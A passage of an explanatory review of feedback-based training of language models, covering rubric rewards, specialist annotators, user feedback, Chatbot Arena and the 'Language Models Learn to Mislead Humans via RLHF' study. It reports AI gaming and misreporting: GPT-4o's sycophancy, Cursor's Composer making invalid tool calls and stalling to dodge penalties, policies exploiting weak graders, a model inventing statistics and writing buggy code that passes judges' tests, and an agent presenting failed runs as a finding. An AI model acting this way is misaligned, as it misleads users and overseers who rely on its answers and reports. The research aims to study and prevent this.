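In a further experiment, the researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which physicians' rubrics were available, and tested on another 1,000.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
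|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Score from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The model-written rubrics did as well as the physicians' when the model writing them had a reference answer to work from. The reference answers seem to have been more useful as a source of criteria than the expert answers were as demonstrations. Penalties made no difference in another test, and removing the importance levels raised the score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are poor at writing penalties because this requires anticipating how an answer will go wrong.

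### Can models write the criteria?

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to write rubrics from the prompt alone. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers with a known human preference, favouring pairs that were hard to judge, for instance because the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Two people wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer combined their work.

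Gemini 3 Flash picked the better answer 56% of the time with no rubric, 58% with a rubric it wrote itself and 85% with the human one. Six other models improved by 22 to 28 percentage points when given human rubrics instead of their own. Generating more rubrics or revising them repeatedly barely helped. Even two criteria chosen at random from the human rubrics raised Gemini's accuracy to 75%.

One of the prompts was "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human-written rubric required noting that the interest rate was missing and asking for it. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3%. Another user wanted a program to convert every possible database query from one language to another. The human-written rubric rewarded saying that this was unrealistic and handling a limited set of queries, while the model-written rubric listed software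 libraries the program should use.

The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary prompts, since the researchers chose pairs to mislead a careless judge. The results also conflict less with HealthBench's than they first appear to, because the models in RubricBench had only the prompt, while the model-written rubrics that matched the physicians' drew on a reference answer. This suggests that a specialist may contribute more by answering the question than by writing the rubric, since a model can often derive the rubric from a good answer.

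Models may be worse at choosing criteria than at thinking of them. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) had models produce a large pool of criteria and then pick a limited number, and found that picking was the main problem. Human examples helped in *RubricRAG* (2026), where a 14-billion-parameter model missed the finer clinical points in HealthBench's rubrics but came closest to them when it could first read human-written rubrics for similar questions.

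In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had a model try out its rubric criteria on sample answers, add missing criteria and remove shallow ones. Scores based on the resulting rubrics matched scores from experts' rubrics 9% more closely than the best rival method's scores did. The improvement doesn't show that model-written rubrics are as good as an expert's.

Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, let a model search for facts and common mistakes before it wrote any criteria. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how specialists at Alibaba can contribute without writing a rubric for each question. They study cases the grader got wrong and revise a set of written principles for their field. The grader then uses the principles to produce criteria for each pair of answers it compares. One specialist's revision,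 whether correct or mistaken, can therefore affect thousands of judgements.

### Answers that satisfy the list

A rubric is a stand-in for quality, so a policy can over-optimise it just as it can a reward model. Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, measured how much of the problem came from the grader and how much from the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with model-written rubrics. In some runs the grader was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap but fairly weak, and in others the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

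Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had just started marking as met, and had three leading models check the same answers. In the medical run with the weak grader, the share of these criteria that all three models judged unmet rose from 39% to 65%. So by the end, according to these stronger models, the policy was earning most of its new points for things its answers did not contain. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

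Most of the errors were simple. The grader gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted an answer that was on the right topic but didn't make the right claim. Each kind accounted for about a third of the 53,447 errors, regardless of the grader. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak grader had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader was still improving.

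*Rubrics as Rewards* also used GPT-4o-mini to grade both the training answers and the HealthBench answers, so some of the 31% gain may come from answers that suited this grader. The gain on multiple-choice questions is smaller but harder to attribute to the grader.

Clear criteria don't prevent every grading error. One human-written rubric in RubricBench required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The grader noted that one answer failed this requirement, then chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. Showing a grader marked examples can help a little. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash mark students' chemistry answers, it agreed with the human markers on 78.0% of criteria, and on 80.7% after seeing five marked answers.

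Mahmoud and colleagues also found that, even with a better grader, judges favored the trained model overall only when they had the rubric. The three leading models compared the medical policy's answers from before and after training with the strong grader. With the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the answers had gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for accuracy and 2.91 for conciseness.

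The likely reason is that 90% of the points in these rubrics rewarded including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding something or on whether a claim was true. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. As training went on, the answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The researchers call this evidence correlational, and people might not have made the same choices as the three models. HealthBench's rubrics are less lopsided, but about three quarters of their points still reward including something.

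Rubrics for writing can have the same bias. The first rubrics in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) scored a model's text above passages from experts' research papers, because they rewarded covering everything and marked experts down for what they had deliberately left out. The researchers had an algorithm revise the rubrics repeatedly until the experts' writing scored higher, including on papers the algorithm had not used for the revisions.

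### Changing the list during training

Yang and colleagues ignore a random part of the rubric at each training step to address the problem of criteria that recur across many prompts. If "well organised" earns points everywhere, a policy can collect them by opening every answer with a bulleted summary. Ignoring the criterion half the time reduces the reward for this habit. When two criteria reward the same thing, ignoring each independently half the time removes both only a quarter of the time, so the researchers also tried removing similar criteria together, which helped further.

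Late in training, the policy trained with random halves of the rubrics averaged 57.4% on science questions under the stronger grader, compared with 50.4% for the policy trained on full rubrics. On medical questions, the scores were 30.1% and 28.2%. Their best scores at any point in training differed much less, by 2.3 points in science and 0.3 in medicine. A developer who knew when to stop training could therefore get most of the benefit with the full rubric.

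Mahmoud and colleagues suggest checking this by putting the rubric into the model's prompt, collecting the answers it writes, and measuring how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to do what the rubric asks without seeing it. With the weak grader, the difference stopped shrinking at roughly the point where the scores given by stronger models peaked, although the weak grader's scores kept rising. The method doesn't require a stronger grader, which in Yang and colleagues' experiments cost 20 times as much as the weak one.

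The rubric can also change. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method that finds wrong answers a rubric would accept because a criterion is missing or vague, then repairs the rubric before training. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model review the whole scoring system every five training steps. It tested each proposed change on recent answers and kept the old system if no change helped. They tried this on fiction-like writing and role-play tasks, where a mistaken criterion does less harm than in medicine.

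### Working as a specialist annotator

Most specialists do this work as contractors, through companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Turing. Investors have valued Surge AI at $25 billion and Mercor at $10 billion, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). The workers include professionals facing layoffs, writers short of work, people with full-time jobs elsewhere and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

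*AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports pay of $100 an hour or more for specialised professionals. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October, according to *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026).

Typical earnings look much lower. Mercor told Dzieza that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the company pays contractors more than $2 million a day. If both figures describe the same period, the average is around $470 a week. An attorney on the advertised rate would earn that in little more than an hour. Either most people earn far less per hour than the advertised rates, or they get only a few hours of work a week.

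In his article, Dzieza follows a woman he calls Katya, who had lost her work in content marketing to AI. After an AI recruiter called Melvin interviewed her, Mercor had her sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people who were writing prompts, ideal answers and detailed criteria. Each task took hours. Managers referred to the company buying the data only as "the client". Two days after she started, the project stopped without warning, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it had been cancelled. Mercor next offered her work rating chatbot conversations. The offer came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after signing.

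Some contractors also object to the terms. *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026), an article on The Lowdown Blog apparently reposted from the Wall Street Journal, describes a worker who thought the contract claimed too much of her intellectual property. She asked to change it, and Melvin replied that this wasn't possible. Mercor says the terms cover only material that people choose to use in a project.

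In September 2026, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* reported that several contractors training OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI tools. Agencies that manage more than 10,000 contractors were auditing them for AI use. The agencies have reason to care because a specialist who pastes in a chatbot's criteria is selling something the client could have generated itself, possibly with the gaps that RubricBench found.

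OpenAI published how many annotators it hired for InstructGPT, how it chose them and how often they agreed with each other. AI companies rarely give the same details about the specialists who help train their current models, and the contractors often can't provide them because nobody has told them whose model they are training. An outsider usually can't find out whether physicians wrote the criteria used to train a chatbot to give medical advice, or whether another model wrote them and no physician checked them.

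## What happens when ordinary users supply the feedback?

A chatbot's users also judge its answers, and they greatly outnumber any team a company could hire. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in a thousand of them clicked a feedback button once, OpenAI would get 500,000 judgements that week, about 15 times the total number of prompts for which InstructGPT's annotators ranked answers.

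Users also usually know what they wanted, whereas InstructGPT's annotators skipped prompts when they couldn't tell what the writer meant. But nobody instructs users to put truth ahead of friendliness. They often can't check a fact because they asked in order to learn it. Someone who gets the friendly but wrong paracetamol answer, which advises two tablets every two hours, may well click the thumbs-up. Users also choose whether to give feedback, and those who do may differ from those who don't.

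Some websites ask users to vote between two answers to the same prompt, which gives developers the same kind of comparison that annotators make. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to only one answer, and a generous user may rate the same text differently from a harsh one. Developers can also record what users do, such as whether a programmer accepts a suggested line of code. This takes no extra effort, so the data cover nearly all users, but the developer has to guess what each action means. A programmer might delete a suggestion because it was wrong or because they changed their plan.

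### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May.

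OpenAI trains these updates with reinforcement learning, using a reward that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

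Suppose, as a made-up example, that a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, training favours the honest answer. If the thumbs signal gets 40% of the weight, both answers score 0.72, and above 40% training favours the flattering one. This can happen even if the thumbs signal accurately predicts what users click.

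OpenAI didn't publish the real weights. It first attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, then in a second account to several changes. Neither account describes an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so it isn't clear how much of the flattery came from users' clicks.

Before release, the update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts. The small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's unease, and it released the update.

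The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use. A model that had learned to flatter would probably do well on all three, and training had already rewarded this model for earning thumbs-up ratings. The testers knew OpenAI's written principles for its models, which discourage sycophancy, so their impressions were a more independent check.

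After the rollback, OpenAI said it would let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to take hands-on testing more seriously, and planned to try some updates on volunteers first. In its earlier account, OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is sensible but hard to measure. Someone who leaves a job with a chatbot's encouragement may not know for a year whether the advice was good, and is unlikely to go back and change a thumbs-up they gave at the time.

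### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false or bad for them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. In existing comparisons of answers, an answer was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a convincingly written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

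*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a theory of how training magnifies this preference. Sycophancy increases if sycophantic answers are more common among the starting model's high-scoring answers than among its answers overall. For example, suppose a model goes along with a user's false assumption in 20% of all its answers, but in 40% of the answers that the reward model scores in the top tenth. Picking the highest-scoring of ten answers would then roughly double the rate of sycophancy, even though most high-scoring answers still correct the user.

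However, preference training may not be where most sycophancy starts. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back. In another, users stated their opinions and then asked for the model's. The third looked for excessive reassurance in personal advice. The table shows the average scores of the three models, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

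| Test | After pretraining | After demonstrations | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Reassures too much | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Most of the increase in reassurance and agreement came from training on demonstrations. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The datasets that triggered the most sycophancy-related activity inside the models were also all sets of demonstrations. The researchers describe this result as suggestive, because a dataset can trigger the activity without having caused the behaviour.

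Other research seems to conflict with this. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which "alignment tuning" increased sycophancy. The two results may be compatible if "alignment tuning" includes training on demonstrations. In any case, the three open models learned from fixed sets of preferences, whereas OpenAI had added a reward based on user clicks in a live product. A model can learn sycophancy from demonstrations and still become more sycophantic when a later reward favours it.

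Sycophancy also can't be measured just by counting how often a model agrees, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a test called SycoDrift, which labels each of the user's claims for whether it is valid, how much is at stake and how open the question is. The grader can then penalise agreement only when the claim needed correcting.

### Learning from what programmers keep

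Users' actions can be better evidence than their stated approval when they soon find out whether an answer worked. In September 2025, the code editor company Cursor announced a new version of Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Programmers press the Tab key to accept a suggestion. Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor had a great deal of data on which suggestions they accepted.

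Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains from a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The model learns from users' actions how likely they are to accept, but Cursor decided how many rejections an accepted suggestion was worth.

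Every 1.5 to 2 hours, Cursor released an updated model and collected new responses to it. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now accept about 303 of 790, so programmers would get about as many useful suggestions and about 30% fewer useless ones. That is an improvement for someone trying to concentrate, but it suggests the model mainly learned when not to make a suggestion.

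In March 2026, according to Daily Dose of DS, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor first tests each version to check that it hasn't got worse in some unexpected way.

In an A/B test, the new model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are modest, and Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The new model was also 10.3% faster, and the speed alone may have pleased users.

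Composer learned to game the reward in two ways. Cursor had been discarding any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. The model also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Asking is often appropriate, but the reward never favored stopping, and the editing rate fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall and changed the reward.

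Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to game than a benchmark, because users need the work done. This is plausible for code that has to run, but user feedback was a weaker check on GPT-4o, whose early users seemed to like the sycophantic version. Even at Cursor, staff caught the second problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, so they still needed a measure besides the reward.

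### Voting between unnamed models

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley opened a website called Chatbot Arena in 2023 to compare models on whatever people wanted to ask. A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can then vote for one, call it a tie, say both are bad or continue the conversation. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose comparisons over scores because they couldn't expect so many people to share a grading standard. They used the Bradley-Terry statistical model to turn the votes into a ranking, and found that the votes agreed well with the judgements of expert raters.

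The site, now called Arena, has become a company that sells evaluation services and works with AI developers, among others. The Next Web (2026) reports that investors valued it at nearly $2 billion. The figures in Angelopoulos's *$100M in eight months* work out to one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Some of those conversations were with a single model, so there was nothing to vote on, but many visitors probably also leave without choosing.

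Other sites have copied the format for particular groups and tasks. The French government runs compar:IA to collect preferences in French, which are scarce in public datasets. On DSArena, a site for data analysis, users upload a dataset and compare two complete reports.

| Site | Votes | People | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | about 240,000 | about 90,000 users | January 2024 |
| Arena (same site) | more than 82 million | more than 10 million visitors a month | June 2026 |
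| compar:IA | more than 250,000 | more than 300,000 visitors | February 2026 |
| DSArena | 2,038 | 779 users | November 2026 |

*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a site that people use without an account or pay. It had 104 models in February 2026, and about 89% of its prompts were in French. After they vote, users see an estimate of the energy each answer used. The team publishes the prompts and votes after removing the roughly 5% of conversations that seem to contain personal data. But some models' licences don't allow developers to train on their answers, which limits the data's use in preference training.

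Schools and universities use the French site compar:IA heavily, which probably explains why science, technology and education make up 32% of the topics. Termignon and colleagues describe the ranking they derive from its votes as indicative because it depends on who visits and what they ask. The same caution applies to any site with self-selected voters, even if it has a large number of them.

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about what voters reward, because it invited users to give reasons for their votes. Of the comparisons with reasons, 60.9% mentioned completeness and 48.5% mentioned accuracy. Reports with more charts also tended to win. When two reports were otherwise evenly matched, a typical difference in the number of charts (one standard deviation) gave the report with more charts about a 63% chance of winning. This estimate accounts for which models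 wrote the reports, how long they took and the reports' length in words.

The researchers also had three AI judges compare 500 pairs of reports. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better charts and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of these pairs (40.5%), while the individual judges chose it 68% to 78% of the time. This comparison favours the judges, because they also decided which report was more correct. With only 37 pairs, the users' result is also consistent with random choice. But it provides no evidence that users put correctness first, even when the data were their own.

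In one of these pairs, the user preferred the report with stronger charts. Two judges favoured the other because it handled incomplete survival data properly and did not treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two things were the same. A user who needed an AI to analyse the data may not know to check for either.

### Tuning a model to the voters

A high place on Arena's leaderboard is good publicity, so developers have a reason to build models that win votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data covering 2 million votes and 243 models. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4. A developer could test several variants privately and publish only the best result. The researchers acknowledged that several of them worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the site.

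Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the model variants are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. The researchers tested this by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points.

Arena replied that the margins of error on the two scores overlapped, so the difference was noise. It also said the size of the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers assumed variants would differ. It estimated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points, and that the advantage would fade as new votes came in. On the usual scale for such scores, an 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of votes, and a 50-point lead 57.1%.

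New votes correct for luck, but they don't help if a developer has picked the variant that is best at charming voters. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, although users who tried it thought it was worse than models ranked below it. According to a press article, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, this may be because Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality". In general, the site's operators saw no harm in this sort of tuning. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, they said that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

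Developers can also train on what visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. Past prompts are useful because some reappear later. In the sample that Cohere received, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

To measure the advantage, the researchers trained versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. With none, the model won 23.5% of its contests on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, it won 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena correctly objected that an AI judge, not human voters, decides these contests. Singh and colleagues pointed out that ArenaHard usually ranks models much as the site's voters do. That agreement may not hold for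 a model trained on the site's own data. The experiment is therefore good evidence of tuning to this kind of prompt, but it doesn't show how far a model would climb in the public ranking.

The rules have since become stricter in some ways. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a score is marked as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release. A developer that wants a ranking shortly before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. Developers can still test several unreleased variants and receive the conversations.

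### When to rely on users

The case for training on users' feedback is strongest when users can see the result themselves. A programmer who keeps an edit has usually had some chance to learn whether it works, and Cursor's small gains came from this kind of evidence. The case is much weaker for medical or personal advice, where a user may approve of an answer long before its consequences are clear.

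Thumbs-down clicks are useful for finding failures even if a developer never puts them into a reward. OpenAI found that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so staff can read those conversations to find out what. Votes on sites like Arena are good evidence of which answers the sites' visitors like. A developer choosing between two equally accurate writing styles could reasonably follow those votes, but one choosing between two models for medical advice would also need someone to check that the answers are correct.

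Developers who train on user approval could measure its effect directly. They could train two copies of a model, one with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and one without, and have specialists grade both for accuracy without knowing which is which. They could also ask users a few weeks later whether the advice had worked. OpenAI's A/B test compared how much users liked two versions of GPT-4o, but without measures like these it couldn't show whether the version they preferred was also better for them.

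## Can people judge work they could not do themselves?

A pharmacist can check a chatbot's advice about a medicine. But AI models now write long programs, run experiments and draft research articles, and even a specialist may not have the time or knowledge to check such work properly. Training a model on people's judgements of this work could teach it to produce work that looks right even when it is wrong.

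### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Training on feedback rewards the answers that judges approve, whether or not they are correct.
2. On some tasks, judges approve many wrong answers.
3. On those tasks, training makes a model's answers more convincing but no more correct.
4. The problem grows as models improve.

The first step follows from the method, because the reward is either a person's verdict or a prediction of it. The other three are empirical, and each could fail even if the ones before it hold. For instance, judges may approve many wrong answers but approve right ones even more often, so giving right answers is still a good way to earn approval.

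Suppose a model's answers are right a share c of the time, and judges approve a share a of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones. Then

approval rate = c × a + (1 − c) × f

In a made-up example, a model is right 60% of the time, and careful judges approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. They approve 70% of its answers overall. Approval would rise by five percentage points if the model were right 70% of the time, and by four if its wrong answers became convincing enough that judges approved 50% of them. With hurried judges, who approve 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the same gain in accuracy would raise approval by only two points, while the same gain in persuasiveness would still raise it by four. Whether a model learns to be more accurate or more persuasive also depends on which is easier for it to learn.

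The formula is also a reason to doubt the last step. If a model is right 95% of the time, the same gain in persuasiveness adds only half a point, because few of its answers are wrong. The problem would still grow if people gave better models harder work, which seems likely, or if the judges got worse.

### Three minutes to check an answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage averaging around 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. These evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

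In the other task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten students with experience of the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write tests and run the program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. For each task, they judged the output of a model before and after RLHF on 250 questions, without knowing which version had produced each answer.

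The researchers tried two reward models for reading. One learned from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs. People usually wrote two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

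| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF | Verdicts that were mistaken, before and after | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

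Training made the models hardly any more accurate, but people approved their wrong answers much more often, by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading set-up and 18.3 in programming. These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't reflect a change in which questions it failed. In the first reading set-up, people judging the trained model did worse than random guessing.

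The judges seemed to be trying just as hard. They used the full three minutes for both reading models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540). When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers instead, the models' errors misled people far less often, which suggests the reward was the cause.

In one reading example, the trained model invented economic statistics to support a wrong answer about open-access journals, and a judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree. In programming, the untrained model's faulty programs typically failed the first test a judge wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five of the judge's tests. The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read, so judges relied more on testing.

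### Stories with the answers cut off

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026). During training, the code cut each story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the story, so it could judge an argument only by how it sounded.

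The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. With accuracy stuck near 50%, it could earn more reward mainly by becoming more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Before training, the model chose B for 88.5% of questions.

They then gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. In the original set-up, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50% during training while the reward went up, a pattern they call reward hacking. With the changes, that pattern disappeared and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

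To test the effect of the missing text, Chandna and colleagues left it out again and kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return. Access to the full story therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but it can't be the only reason the reward hacking stopped. The newer model or the added reasoning probably mattered too. This test doesn't support their claim, made in the summary, that the reward hacking was "entirely" due to the missing text.

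The rerun covered only one of the three set-ups, reading with the Chatbot Arena reward. The repaired model was still wrong 28% of the time, but no people judged its answers, and nobody has tested whether they would notice the errors. A model's remaining errors can become more convincing even as it becomes more accurate. In the programming task, the code had cut off the end of about a third of the problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain that model.

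The original researchers replied that these restrictions were part of the design. They said they withheld the article from the reward model to imitate people who have too little time to check a long one. They also argued that cutting texts short is common in training, since many companies can't afford to train on long ones. The point about hurried people has some merit, but the judges in the study had the passage and could consult it. The published paper also mentioned neither restriction and presented its training as standard practice.

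Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback, most familiarly as sycophancy. They doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is when paid annotators give the feedback.

The human verdicts are still useful evidence despite the unusual training. Before RLHF, people in this comparison already approved 41% to 47% of the wrong reading answers and 30% of the wrong programs, which supports the claim that judges sometimes approve many wrong answers. There is now much less evidence that ordinary training makes this worse, and most of it comes from the programming task, where the reward came from two easy tests rather than a model of human preferences.

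### When checking is easier than doing

The main counter-argument is that judging is usually easier than doing. The people who taught a simulated robot to do backflips could not have controlled its joints, but they could see which of two clips looked more like a backflip. Similarly, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but checking that 83 × 97 works takes one multiplication. If most work is like this, people can guide models on tasks well beyond their own abilities.

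People can judge work they could not do themselves when they can tell from the result alone that it is right. They often fail when they have to confirm that something is absent, for example that a program has no bugs, a literature review misses no studies or a contract has no loopholes. One failed test proves that a program has a bug, but a program that passes three tests may still fail on inputs nobody tried. To be sure, a judge may have to redo much of the work.

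Judges also need enough time. A 5,000-token passage is about 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, but Wen and colleagues allowed three. People with no time limit gave the official answers, so the task was within human ability. The reading experiment therefore mostly tests the effect of too little time, rather than too little skill. A developer could pay for 20 minutes instead of three, at several times the cost. More time helps less when the judge lacks the knowledge, or when specialists disagree, as physicians did on more than a fifth of the HealthBench cases.

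The researchers suggested studying more and less capable judges, but they did not vary the judges' skill or time in this study. So it isn't clear whether an expert with an hour would have resisted the trained model's arguments or only taken longer to accept them.

Checking work is even harder when the model that produced it was trained to pass the check. Simple tests catch many accidental bugs because nobody designed those bugs to escape them. The programming experiment showed that they are much less useful against a model trained to pass simple tests. A developer can keep some checks out of training, but people tend to check for the same things, and the model in that experiment passed judges' tests it had never seen.

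Automatic checks can also mislead people about which work models do well. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic tests with human review of an AI agent's code on 18 issues from two open-source projects. METR, which evaluates AI models, suggested that people may overestimate how useful models are in practice if models are much better at tasks a program can score, because much practical work can't be scored that way.

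### Specialists grading their own kind of work

The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, where it knew what a good result looked like. The first round used six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the standards it sets for its employees.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about what those models could do.

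That mistake would be hard to spot from the written conclusion alone, because a claim that models failed 22% of the time looks like a real result. To catch it, the reader has to ask why the runs returned nothing and check the settings. Someone who has run similar experiments is likely to think of this, but other readers may be impressed by the finding.

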